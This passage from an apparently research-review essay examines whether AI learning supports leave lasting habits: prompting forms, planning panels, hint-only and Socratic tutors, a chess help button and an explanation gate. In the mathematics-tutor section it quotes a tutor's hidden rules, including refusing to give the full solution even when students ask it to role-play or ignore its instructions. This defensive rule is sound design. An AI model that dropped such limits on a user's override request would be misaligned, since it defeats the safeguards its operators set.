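Darvishi and colleagues concluded that students tended to rely on the AI without learning from it. Their comparison shows that students still needed the prompts to do their best work, but it is weaker evidence of how much they had learned, because every student received the prompts for the first four weeks. Students who lost the prompts may still have written better feedback than if they had never seen them. Measuring how much of the benefit lasted would have required another group that never received prompts.

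Roll and colleagues (2011) had better results with geometry students. Their software tracked how students used hints in a tutoring program and gave feedback on common misuses, such as guessing quickly or clicking through the hints to reach the answer. In an experiment, they gave 67 students this feedback along with lessons on seeking help and help with assessing their own knowledge. The students used hints better while the support was on, and continued to do so on new geometry material during the following month, when it was off. But they did not learn noticeably more geometry.

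In a study by Bannert and colleagues (2015), 35 university students chose questions to remind themselves to plan and monitor their reading, and decided when each question should appear, before studying a set of linked web pages. Another 35 studied without prompts. The students with prompts spent more time on the relevant pages and did better on questions that required them to apply what they had read. Three weeks later, both groups studied again without prompts, and the group that had used prompts still did better on such questions.

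In Wecker and Fischer's experiment (2011), 126 participants learned a strategy for arguing online with the help of on-screen prompts. The researchers varied whether the prompts faded and whether a peer monitored how well the learner followed the strategy. Participants who had both fading and peer monitoring knew the strategy better afterwards than those who had only one or neither. The researchers attributed this to learners with a peer using the strategy more after the prompts had faded. Another person's checking also helped learners in the roller-coaster classes when prompts were withdrawn. The experiment does not show whether learners still use the strategy weeks later with nobody watching.

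The newest of these experiments, Yuan's *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* (2026), followed 92 Chinese undergraduates who wrote essays in English. From week 2 to week 5, they wrote one essay a week with a chatbot that offered coaching when, for instance, the word count stalled or a claim was weak. One group got ready-made prompts, such as a suggestion to review the thesis statement. The other group got messages about their own drafts, which pointed to a specific issue, explained why a strategy would help, and asked an open question. The chatbot offered coaching at most twice per essay, so no student had more than eight rounds.

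The students wrote test essays without AI in weeks 1, 6 and 9 and filled in a questionnaire about their dependency on AI, scored from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Group | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported dependency | Personalized messages | 3.01 | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Self-reported dependency | Ready-made prompts | 3.10 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Essay score (out of 100) | Personalized messages | 70.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
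| Essay score (out of 100) | Ready-made prompts | 69.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

In week 9, about four weeks after the last coached essay, the group with personalized messages still reported less dependency. The gap was 0.22 points, or 0.78 standard deviations, although 0.08 points of it already existed in week 1. Essay scores also favoured that group, but not by enough to conclude that its writing had improved more (p = 0.101).

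The lower dependency scores are hard to interpret because the questionnaire partly measures how useful people find AI. A lower score may therefore reflect a lower opinion of the tool rather than greater independence. People who used the Microsoft panels also rated the AI as less helpful. Both of Yuan's groups received prompts, so the study can't show what lasting effect prompting itself had. The students wrote the test essays without AI, so there is no record of how they used an ordinary chatbot after the coaching ended.

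### Which effects lasted

These experiments differ in who had to notice the moment for action, and in what learners received besides prompts.

| Study | Who noticed the moment to act | What learners had besides standard prompts | After the support ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darvishi and colleagues | Software | Nothing, or a checklist afterwards | Worse feedback than with continued prompts, less so with the checklist |
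| Roll and colleagues | Software | Lessons on seeking help and support for self-assessment | Better use of hints for a month |
| Bannert and colleagues | Students, who planned their prompts in advance | Control over the questions and their timing | Better application of new material after three weeks |
| Wecker and Fischer | Software, then a peer as well | Monitoring by the peer | More use of the strategy once the prompts had faded |
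| Yuan | Software | Reasons and questions about the student's own draft | Lower self-reported dependency after four weeks, with writing benefits uncertain |

Effects lasted most clearly when learners took some part in regulating their own work or learned how to do it, and were most clearly lost when software found the weak comments and students only had to respond. This fits Perkins and Salomon's account, because students who plan when they will need a prompt are already practising detection. Roll and colleagues' result fits the account less well, since their software also caught the errors for the students. The lessons and self-assessment may have compensated for that, but the experiment tested all the components together.

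Bannert and colleagues found an effect three weeks after a single session with prompts, while Darvishi and colleagues' students reverted after four weeks of prompts, so the length of the support does not explain the pattern. Similarity between the old and new settings does not explain it either, because Darvishi and colleagues' students were still doing the same kind of review. Similarity may be necessary for a habit to survive, as the rehearsal studies suggest, but not sufficient.

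The pattern is only suggestive, because five experiments can't separate the effects of this many features, especially when the outcomes range from hint use to a questionnaire score. Only the experiments by Darvishi and colleagues and by Wecker and Fischer varied two features independently. The study with the discouraging result also compared students who lost their prompts with students who kept them, which is a harder test than comparing them with students who never had any. The choice of comparison group may therefore explain some of the contrast between lasting and vanishing effects.

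Explaining why a strategy helps would be the easiest of these features to add to a chatbot, but older research conflicts on whether it makes people keep using the strategy. Pressley and colleagues cite six studies to support the claim that people use a trained strategy for longer if they are told it improves performance. Kramer and Engle taught some children when and why rehearsal helps. Those children could describe the strategy better afterwards but did not consistently use it.

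In *The Role of Feedback in Mnemonic Strategy Training*, Collier tested whether giving children a reason to rehearse helps them keep doing it, using the training procedure from the 1967 memory game with 84 children in kindergarten and first grade. Some children heard a simple reason and others did not, and the feedback also varied. Two days later, all the trained groups were still rehearsing more than before, including those given no reason. On a new task, they rehearsed no more than children without training. Feedback attributing success to rehearsal improved the children's judgments of which strategies were useful, but those judgments did not explain whether they kept rehearsing.

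## Interfaces that structure what the user asks

Most people can write a clear prompt when asked, but many don't otherwise. The EPFL form and the Microsoft panels both made people do so for a while. Brender and colleagues found no significant difference in how students prompted after removing the form, whereas Kewenig and colleagues did find a difference after removing the panels. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the EPFL experiment was too small to detect an effect as modest as the one in the Microsoft study.

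### What the form changed

Of the 143 students in the robotics course, 58 volunteered for the paid experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 26 to the form and 32 to ordinary ChatGPT. Their analysis covers the second lab session, the last with the form, and the third, when everyone used ordinary ChatGPT. In each session the students programmed for 75 minutes and took short tests before and after. The second session was about finding the shortest path through a map, and the third was about particle filters, which estimate a robot's position from unreliable sensor readings.

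Teaching assistants sorted the 702 prompts from these two sessions into requests for code, questions about concepts and requests for debugging. They also marked whether each prompt was aimed at understanding, referred to specific details and made a clear request. A prompt that described the problem and asked for an explanation counted as clear, but one that only mentioned a bug and included it did not.

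The form had little effect even while students were using it. The two groups sent similar types of prompts, mostly requests for code, and did not differ significantly on any of the three qualities individually. They differed only when prompt type and quality were combined, with clear requests for code more common among students using the form (chi-square = 8.57, p = 0.036). In the third session, without the form, this difference was no longer significant (chi-square = 4.69, p = 0.196). Students also typed more of their prompts themselves while they had the form, but that difference disappeared too. The groups did not differ in test scores or on programming tasks in either session.

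The one difference in clarity may be due to chance. Three types of prompt and three qualities make nine tests in each session. If the form had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The tests overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but a p-value of 0.036 is weak evidence when it is the smallest of nine.

Even if the difference is real, the students may not have been more careful. The software assembled each prompt from the completed fields, which could make a request look orderly even if little thought went into it. The form may also have discouraged quick questions. Among students who had it, 46% sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of the others. If students skipped their careless questions, a larger share of their prompts would be clear, even if they wrote none of them better. In either case, they would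 have little to carry over to an empty text box.

Brender and colleagues singled out clear requests for code because students who made more of them in the third session learned more, whichever group they were in. The evidence for this is also weak, because the statistical model had eight predictors for 54 students and a similar analysis of the second session found nothing significant. Students who already understand the material may also find it easier to write a clear request.

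Across both groups, the average share of clear prompts fell from 37.5% to 16.5% in the third session, perhaps because the topic was harder. The paper gives the chi-square statistics but not the percentages for each group, so we can't calculate a retained share.

### What the students thought of it

After the third session, the researchers asked the students who had used the form what they wanted to use in future. Of these students, 60% chose only ordinary ChatGPT, 12% chose only the form, 20% were willing to use both, and 8% wanted neither.

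The students who wanted only ChatGPT gave 40 justifications, some of which contained more than one reason:

| Reason for preferring ChatGPT alone | Mentions |
|---|---|
| The form added nothing of value | 14 |
| ChatGPT's interface was better | 11 |
| They were used to ChatGPT | 9 |
| They used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | 5 |
| They had access to more advanced models | 3 |
| They disliked having to fill in several fields | 2 |
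| They had a subscription | 1 |

Few students complained about the fields themselves, but far more saw no benefit in them. In Perkins and Salomon's terms, these students would fail at deciding to act, even if they noticed the occasion and knew what to write. One student, though, reported learning to write better prompts and planned to apply this in ChatGPT. Others liked the form because they mistakenly believed that the model behind it had been trained on the course material.

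Students who had used the form also rated ChatGPT in general as easier to use (by 0.76 standard deviations), more effective and more enjoyable than the other students did. The Microsoft panels, by contrast, lowered people's ratings of the AI. The timing of the questions may explain the difference. Microsoft's participants answered straight after working with the panels, while the EPFL students answered after a session without the form. A constraint could lower people's opinion of a chatbot while the constraint is in place, then raise their opinion of the ordinary chatbot afterwards.

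### What the panels changed

The Microsoft panels appeared after a participant typed a first request. The first panel offered options for the brief's message, audience, intended effect on that audience, main aim, and depth. The second offered ways of analysing the problem, a structure for the brief, and points to consider. An AI system generated these options from the participant's request and earlier choices. Participants could edit them or ask for different ones.

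The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Participants wrote one brief advising a city on a four-day week for its employees and another advising a company's client on launching hybrid work. Half wrote the city brief first. For their first brief, 153 people had the panels, while 144 used the same chat window and document editor without them.

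| Measure | First brief, panels group | First brief, others | Second brief, panels group | Second brief, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the task | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Prompt score (0 to 39) | Not scored | Not scored | 14.43 | 11.07 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The panels improved the quality of the first brief by g = 0.29, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. On the second brief, written without the panels, the advantage was 0.21. The clearest gain in the rubric scores for the second brief was in how well people framed the problem for their reader, which the first panel had prompted them to think about.

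The panels made the first brief slower and more tiring. The extra workload came mostly from prompting the AI, managing the tool and keeping track of ideas. Participants also rated their sense of control a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale. On the second brief, the groups no longer differed reliably in time or workload, so the better prompts took no measurable extra effort. This may help the behaviour last, because people are more likely to keep doing something that has become easy.

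The recall results are less certain. Only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey, and an answer counted as correct if it named the topic of either brief. In the researchers' model, the panels multiplied the odds of recalling the first topic by 5.07, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.21 to 21.25.

### Weaknesses in the Microsoft evidence

Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan before collecting the data. Readers therefore can't rule out that the researchers made some scoring or modelling choices after seeing the results.

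A language model, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs. Its first scores gave extra credit for layout, which would have favoured the panels group because its briefs had more headings, so the researchers removed all formatting and had the briefs scored again. On the 107 briefs that people also rated, the final scores correlated moderately with the human ratings (0.66). The human raters, who saw the briefs with their formatting, found a much larger advantage for the panels group than the model's scores showed, especially in how feasible its proposals were. Bias in the model towards that group is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though formatting may have influenced the human raters.

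A language model also scored the prompts for the second brief on how fully people stated goals and divided up the work, both of which the panels had made them do. This is a fair test of whether people kept doing these things, but a higher score does not show that their prompts were better in other respects.

Of the 297 participants, 119 pasted at least half of the wording of the task reminder or scenario into their prompts, even though the researchers offered a £20 bonus for each of the five best briefs on each task. The researchers gave all 119 a prompt score of zero. They included 56 of the 153 people who had used the panels (36.6%) and 63 of the 144 who had not (43.8%).

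That difference in pasting could easily be due to chance, but it accounts for part of the gap in prompt scores. Among people who didn't paste, the average score works out at about 22.8 for the panels group and 19.7 for the others. If 40% of each group had pasted, the overall gap would have been about 1.9 points instead of 3.4. If the panels did discourage pasting, 3.4 is the right figure, because writing one's own request is part of using a chatbot carefully.

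Daily AI use before the experiment was also somewhat less common in the panels group (38.6%) than among the others (52.8%). The researchers adjusted for this difference when testing the briefs and the prompts, but the average prompt scores in the table are unadjusted.

### How uncertain the retained share is

Dividing 0.21 by 0.29 gives a retained share of about 0.72. The earlier figure of 0.79 is higher because it uses scores adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

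Neither figure is precise, because the advantage on the first brief is only 2.6 times its standard error, which is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the experiment. The adjusted advantages are 0.089 and 0.070 points, each with a standard error of 0.034.

Fieller's method finds the range of ratios that fit such results. It multiplies the first advantage by a candidate value for the retained share, such as 0.5, to predict the second advantage. The candidate fits if this prediction is less than 1.96 standard errors (the usual limit for a 95% interval) from the observed second advantage.

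| Candidate retained share | Predicted second advantage | Observed minus predicted | Standard error | Distance in standard errors | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.034 | 2.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.089 | −0.019 | 0.043 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.178 | −0.108 | 0.070 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.356 | −0.286 | 0.133 | 2.1 | No |

The standard errors in the table account for the same people having written both briefs. The results are consistent with any share from about 0.04 to 3.0, so the advantage could have almost vanished or tripled after the panels were removed.

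*Ratios* (2007), a short guide to such calculations, explains that the interval has no finite limits if the denominator is not significantly different from zero. Microsoft's experiment was only just large enough to avoid this.

These shares also describe the quality of the briefs, not the way people prompted. Kewenig and colleagues scored prompts only for the second brief, so there is no earlier gap in prompting to compare with the later one. Neither experiment shows how much of the improvement in prompting lasted, although Microsoft's found some difference after the panels were removed.

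### What 26 and 32 students can reveal

An experiment with too few participants can miss a real effect. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest true effect that an experiment of a given size would usually find. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time, and a result counts as a finding if p is below 0.05.

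For two groups, the calculation needs only their sizes if the effect is measured in standard deviations:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/26 + 1/32) = 2.80 × 0.264 ≈ 0.74

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors by which a result must differ from zero to count as significant. The 0.84 is the number of additional standard errors the true difference needs for 80% of experiments to pass that limit. The square root is the standard error of the difference between groups of 26 and 32.

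An experiment the size of EPFL's could therefore reliably detect only a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. In the Microsoft experiment, the difference in prompt scores after removal was 0.29 standard deviations, and the difference in the quality of the briefs was 0.21. The table shows how often experiments of each size would find differences this large, if they were real:

| True difference in standard deviations | Chance of a significant result with 26 and 32 people | Chance with 153 and 144 people |
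|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 13% | 44% |
| 0.29 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.74 | 80% | Over 99% |

If the form had left as large an effect on prompting as the panels did, an experiment like EPFL's would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Its non-significant result in the third session was therefore likely whether the form had left an effect of that size or none.

These figures are approximate because they apply to an average score, while Brender and colleagues compared counts of different kinds of prompts. Some students also sent many more prompts than others, which affects the precision in ways the formula doesn't account for. Even so, these details are unlikely to close the gap between 0.74 and 0.29. The researchers named the small sample as a limitation.

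The right-hand column is also a reason for caution about the Microsoft result. If the true advantage on the second brief was 0.21, a repeat of the experiment with the same number of people would find a significant difference less than half the time. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, because only the larger estimates reach significance. The true carry-over may therefore be smaller than 0.21.

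### A significant result followed by a non-significant one

Showing a decline in the EPFL result would require a test of the change itself. The apparent decline comes from one p-value being below 0.05 and the next not, which can happen even when the underlying effect is the same.

In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives an extreme example of how two identical experiments could easily produce different p-values. A p-value of 0.005 looks like strong evidence and one of 0.2 looks like none. They correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so if the experiments were identical, the difference between the estimates would be only 1.1 times its own standard error.

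The two EPFL p-values, 0.036 and 0.196, are closer together than that. Treated in the same way, they correspond to 2.1 and 1.3 standard errors, a difference of about 0.8, which is 0.6 times its own standard error. This calculation is only an illustration, because a chi-square statistic comparing several categories is not a single effect, and the same students took part in both sessions. It does show that we can learn little about a decline from the two p-values.

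Kewenig and colleagues found no significant decline between their two briefs, but the margins of error were too wide to show that the advantage lasted in full. Their stronger evidence is that the panels group was still ahead on the second brief in the quality of both its writing and its prompts.

In the EPFL experiment, two sessions with the form did not produce a large lasting change in prompting, though they may have produced a small one.

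### Delay, old habits and generated fields

The two experiments also differed in ways that could produce a real difference in what people kept:

| | EPFL form | Microsoft panels |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Three fixed forms | Options generated from the user's request |
| Time with the support | Two lab sessions | One brief |
| When the test came | In the next lab session | Straight after the first brief |
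| Interface during the test | Ordinary ChatGPT | The same writing tool without the panels |
| New task | A different kind of algorithm | Another brief about working arrangements |
| Unit scored | Each prompt | Everything a person typed to the AI |

Delay is the simplest explanation. Microsoft's participants started the second brief with the panels fresh in mind, and most would have finished it within 15 minutes. The EPFL students had to remember the form from one lab session to the next, although they had also used it for longer, which should have helped. Neither team tested the same people both immediately and after a delay, so nobody can tell how quickly the Microsoft effect would have faded.

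Established habits may also have mattered more at EPFL than at Microsoft. Once the form was gone, EPFL students returned to a program that many of them already used in their own way, and a familiar interface can trigger familiar behaviour. Microsoft's participants were experienced too, and nearly half used AI every day, but they wrote the second brief in the experimenters' tool, where they had just written their first, so the tool may have reminded them of the panels. Brender and colleagues concluded that two sessions were too few to change the way students worked. In their later experiment with AI tutors, they guided students for six weeks.

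Generated options could teach users more than fixed fields do, or less. The generated options are specific to the task, so they can show a user what a well-specified request for that brief would look like. A fixed field only names the kind of information required and leaves the user to work out what belongs there. Kewenig and colleagues cite earlier research in which generated controls gave people more precise control over an AI system than fixed ones did. But a user who picks from a list of possible structures gets less practice in thinking of one than a user who has to fill in a blank.

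Because the tasks were so similar, people might also have reused the content of the options without learning to specify their goals. Someone whose first panel suggested a pilot scheme, a timeline and the effects on managers could put the same points into a second brief about working arrangements. The brief would be better and the prompt would look more detailed, but the same person might type a single vague sentence when given an unrelated task, such as a letter of complaint.

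The Microsoft experiment had no group with fixed fields, so it can't show whether generating the fields made any difference. It also tested the goal and planning panels only as a pair. Either panel alone, or a printed checklist, might have worked as well.

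## Chatbots that withhold, delay or question

The EPFL form and the Microsoft panels targeted what people typed. Other designs keep an ordinary text box and change the chatbot's response, so a user who asks for an answer gets a hint, a question or a wait. These users mostly get no lessons in prompting and no fields to imitate, so if they still ask for help differently once a chatbot answers freely, they can't simply be remembering a form.

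### How a chatbot withholds an answer

A hint-only tutor can be an ordinary chatbot with longer instructions. In the school mathematics experiment, which took place in Turkey, the plain chatbot and the guarded tutor both ran on GPT-4 and looked the same. They differed only in instructions that students never saw, examples of which appear in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The plain chatbot's instructions contain the problem and tell the model to do as the student asks. The guarded tutor's instructions also contain the solution, a list of likely mistakes, and rules for giving help:

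1. Ask what the student has done so far and where they are stuck, and give no help before they reply.
2. If the student has made a mistake, point it out and explain it.
3. Start with as little information as possible, and add more if the student still struggles.
4. Never give the full solution, even if the student asks the chatbot to play a role or ignore its instructions.
5. If the student produces the right answer unaided, confirm it and ask for an explanation.

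In one problem, students have to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, here 2/3, so the answer is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. If a student hasn't started, the tutor asks what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student says the slope is 2, the tutor points out that they read the slope off the equation before rearranging it.

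For the later EPFL experiment, Brender and colleagues built two tutors on GPT-5 and connected both to the course's slides, exercises, solutions and forum answers. The questioning, or Socratic, tutor replies with open-ended questions and leaves the student to work out the solution. The prompt-refinement tutor checks whether each prompt is specific, and whether it either shows what the student already understands or asks a focused question about a concept. If a prompt fails either check, the tutor gives brief feedback and two suggested rewrites. The student can pick one or revise the original, and gets help only once the prompt passes.

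### Why people might ask differently afterwards

A hint-only tutor won't give a student the answer on request, but it will give a hint when the student shows part of a solution. After enough of these exchanges, a student may start showing work routinely. The message logs from the mathematics experiment are consistent with this. Students with the guarded tutor sent more messages per problem than students with the plain chatbot, and the number grew over the four sessions. They also learned to attempt answers and ask for help, whereas students with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer.

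However, a plain chatbot answers a bare request at once. Students who adopted a routine because nothing else worked may drop it as soon as they switch to a plain chatbot.

Socratic questions could have a more lasting effect because they show students what to ask. A student who has often been asked why an estimate might be wrong may ask the next chatbot the same question. The student may also understand the subject better by then, and so be able to ask more specific questions.

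Either kind of tutor may still have little lasting effect on students' habits, because it interrupts every time and so gives them little practice in noticing for themselves when to stop and think.

### Six weeks with a questioning tutor

Brender and colleagues randomly assigned students to the questioning tutor or the prompt-refinement tutor for six weeks. Students programmed for 75 minutes in each of three lab sessions during that time, so they had less than four hours of guided practice. They then spent three weeks on a project in teams of four, and could use the same course chatbot without either tutor's rules. The project is a much longer test of later chatbot use than the single lab session after the EPFL form or the second brief in the Microsoft experiment.

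The researchers classified each student by how often they asked for code, debugging or understanding, and by how well they specified their prompts. They then grouped students with similar profiles. In the last guided session, the groups were spread across the two tutors in much the same way. In the project, they were not:

| Main pattern in the project | After the questioning tutor (29 students) | After the prompt-refinement tutor (23 students) |
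|---|---|---|
| Seeking understanding, with well-specified prompts | 13 (45%) | 4 (17%) |
| Asking for code, with well-specified prompts | 14 (48%) | 11 (48%) |
| Debugging, with poorly specified prompts | 2 (7%) | 8 (35%) |

The prompt-refinement tutor had corrected students' prompts for six weeks, yet its students were the more likely to write poorly specified ones afterwards.

Without an untreated group, it is impossible to tell which tutor caused the difference. If 45% of students who had never used either tutor would have sought understanding in the project, the questioning tutor had no lasting effect and the prompt-refinement tutor did harm. If the untreated figure were 17%, the questioning tutor would account for the whole difference.

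The prompt-refinement tutor could plausibly have harmed students' learning. In the third lab session, students pasted 17 of its 35 suggested rewrites unchanged. Because they could always choose a ready-made prompt, they may not have learned to judge their own, as the guidance hypothesis about feedback would predict.

The counts are also small. The researchers' test of the whole table gives p = 0.017, but the debugging row contributes more to that result than the understanding row. For the understanding row alone, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.04. Moving one of the 13 students to a different row would raise p to about 0.08.

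The apparent emergence of the effect after guidance ended also calls for caution, because the student categories differed between phases. The researchers grouped students afresh in each phase and found four patterns in the lab session but three in the project. Students labelled "Debuggers" in the lab session wrote well-specified prompts, while those given that label in the project wrote poorly specified ones.

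Students also chose whether to take part, and the researchers paid those who did. Of the 172 students on the course, 66 took part in the third lab session and 52 volunteered to use the course chatbot during the project. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but the students who remained may not have been. Students rated the questioning tutor as less helpful for learning, and if those who disliked it most avoided the project chatbot, the ones who remained may have been unusually keen to understand. Teamwork could also have affected the results, because a student whose team left the debugging to them would seem inclined to debug whichever tutor they had used.

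The learning results favour the questioning tutor. In the third session, its students gained 0.72 standard deviations more between the two tests than the others did, but they had started 0.52 behind, so they finished only about 0.20 ahead.

### A journal that only asks questions

*Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) makes a stronger claim about habits on weaker evidence. The paper is about Actor's Note, a journaling tool for actors, who often write in their character's voice while preparing a role. The tool reads the script and asks three questions a day that suit the stage of rehearsal, but it will not write any of the journal.

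In a 14-day study, 29 actors kept a journal for a baseline period, then spent one phase writing with a tool that asked them questions and one writing freely without it, in random order. With the questions, they found writing less of a burden and used a wider vocabulary. After the tool was removed, they rated how much they recalled its style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions, averaging 4.87 on a seven-point scale. Kang concludes that the tool left "a lasting cognitive habit".

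An average of 4.87 is less than one point above the middle of the scale. Participants knew what the tool was for, and after days of answering questions, they may easily have recalled what those questions were like. The rating did not measure the actors' unaided skill or their later use of a chatbot.

The design did allow a better test, because half of the actors wrote without help after using the tool and the other half did so before. If asking such questions had become a habit, the first group's unaided entries should have raised more questions about the character than the second group's. Kang's paper doesn't report this comparison.

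### Avoiding harm without leaving a habit

The mathematics experiment has far more participants and a true control group, but it measured a different outcome, performance on an exam taken without help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) followed nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with a chatbot or with only their books and notes, and then everyone took the exam.

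| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Difference with the plain chatbot | +0.137 | −0.054 |
| Difference with the guarded tutor | +0.361 | −0.004 |

The loss of 0.054 is 17% of the untreated group's exam score. With a standard error of 0.022, its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3% to a loss of about 30%, so the plain chatbot probably did harm, but the amount is uncertain. The interval for the guarded tutor runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. The guarded tutor therefore largely avoided the harm, and there is no sign that it taught students more than books and notes did.

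The guarded tutor differed from the plain chatbot in accuracy as well as in its refusal to give answers. The researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. The guarded tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions, so its students might have learned more only because it didn't mislead them.

To test whether the chatbot's false solutions had misled students, the researchers matched each exam problem to a similar practice problem. If students had been misled, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong through faulty reasoning. The researchers found no clear sign of this, although such errors did lower practice scores. They concluded that students were copying answers without following the reasoning. Newer models make far fewer mistakes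 in school mathematics, so a plain chatbot would probably raise practice scores by more now, and copying would be even more tempting.

Comparing the guarded tutor with the plain chatbot is a fairer test of the guard itself. Students with the guarded tutor scored 0.224 higher in mathematics than students with the plain chatbot in practice and 0.050 higher in the exam, so about 22% of the difference in scores remained. That difference includes the benefit of correct solutions, and the exam removed the chatbot as well as the guard.

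The exam results don't show whether the guarded tutor taught students to use a chatbot well, because a student can know as much algebra as the untreated group and still ask ChatGPT for homework answers. To detect a habit, the researchers would have needed a fifth session in which they gave every student with a chatbot the plain one and counted how many began by asking for the answer. Students who had used the guarded tutor might have kept showing their work, or they might have stopped as soon as they noticed it was no longer required.

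The students' own impressions gave them no obvious reason to use a chatbot carefully. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The timing may also have been unusually favourable to new habits. PsyPost notes that chatbots were still a novelty in autumn 2023, when the experiment took place. People who have used a plain chatbot for years already have a way of asking questions that they can return to.

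In a smaller experiment, *Alfred* (Orlando, Groshev and Castelló Ferrer, 2026), some of the 36 participants received hints that a robotic arm projected onto the desk beside a handwritten problem. The others used ChatGPT on a laptop. The two groups scored similarly on a quadratic equation with help. Like the mathematics experiment, this one then tested unaided skill. On another equation about 35 minutes later, the robot group averaged 7.0 out of 10 and the ChatGPT group 4.4. The robot could have mattered as much as the hints, and because no group received neither kind of help, the gap might again reflect harm from the plain chatbot.

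### A help button in chess training

The mathematics exams came straight after practice. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, later ran a chess experiment with Stefanos Poulidis that included tests weeks after the training. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025) reports that experiment.

The participants were 216 members of chess clubs, about half of them 18 or younger, and each had trained for at least a year. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that they were offered a base payment of $10 and bonuses of up to $150. For 12 weeks they played training games against a chess program set to their level. According to Poulidis's project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, an alert appeared when a position contained an important opportunity, so players knew there was a best move to find but not what it was. After the player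 moved, the program confirmed the choice or explained the move they had missed.

Players in one group got only the alerts, while players in the other group could also click a button at any time to see the best move and the idea behind it.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that chess players who received only alerts improved by 64%, while those who could also click a button to look up moves improved by 30%. The button hurt learning mostly when players used it in positions that were difficult but within their ability. Looking up trivial moves, or moves far beyond their ability, made little difference. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but stronger players lost no less than beginners.

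Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that the gap persisted in tests weeks after training ended, but does not give its size. Restricting help can thus have a lasting effect on what people can do alone.

Part of the effect may be due to the amount of practice, since players with the button completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, this difference would cut a gain of 64% to about 49%, accounting for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The estimate is crude, because players probably learn less from the last games of a long course than from the first ones. The button itself may have led them to play less, since many said that clicking made their games less satisfying.

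Players who could use the button freely did so about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth. They knew this was bad for their chess. Glessmer reports that when asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of them picked no tips at all, the most popular option. But other students switch guardrails off when they can, so a stated preference for a restriction may not predict whether people would keep it on.

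The experiment measured a lasting difference in unaided skill, but it did not test later restraint, because the alerts-only group did not get the button after week 12. Although they had become better players, they had never had to resist an easy answer, and they might have clicked as often as the others had.

### Explaining the code before using it

In the designs described so far, the chatbot withholds the answer. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) instead let the model write everything and put the constraint just before the user could accept the output.

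The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a framework for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a course timetable in React. One group worked without AI, another used an AI coding assistant freely, and the third had to pass an explanation gate. When participants in the third group tried to insert generated code, a locked window appeared in which they had to explain how the code worked. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5. The window unlocked at a score of 3, which required an account of cause and effect. For lower scores, the model generated two or three guiding questions. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

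The researcher then switched off the AI and added a bug to each program. The bug made courses disappear from the timetable when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it alone.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the finished program (0 to 100) | 65.2 | 92.4 | 89.1 |
| Minutes spent building it | 88.4 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

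The gate added about 16 minutes and raised the repair rate by 38 percentage points. This is a large effect on unaided skill, but the test favoured the gate. Participants had spent the extra minutes answering a question about how the code handled "state updates", and the planted bug was a fault in how the program updated its state. Of those who repaired the bug after using the gate, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A bug in another part of the program would have shown whether the gate had improved their understanding more generally.

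The experiment also did not measure later chatbot use, though its results hint at what to look for. Among the people with unrestricted AI, the six who repaired the bug had asked the assistant to explain its code an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. Those six were voluntarily doing something close to what the gate required of others. If the gate left a habit, its users would ask for explanations as those six did when they next used an assistant without it. Sankaranarayanan notes that the gate does not change how people prompt, and 72% of its users at first found it annoying or an obstacle.

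### Contributing before the chatbot will write

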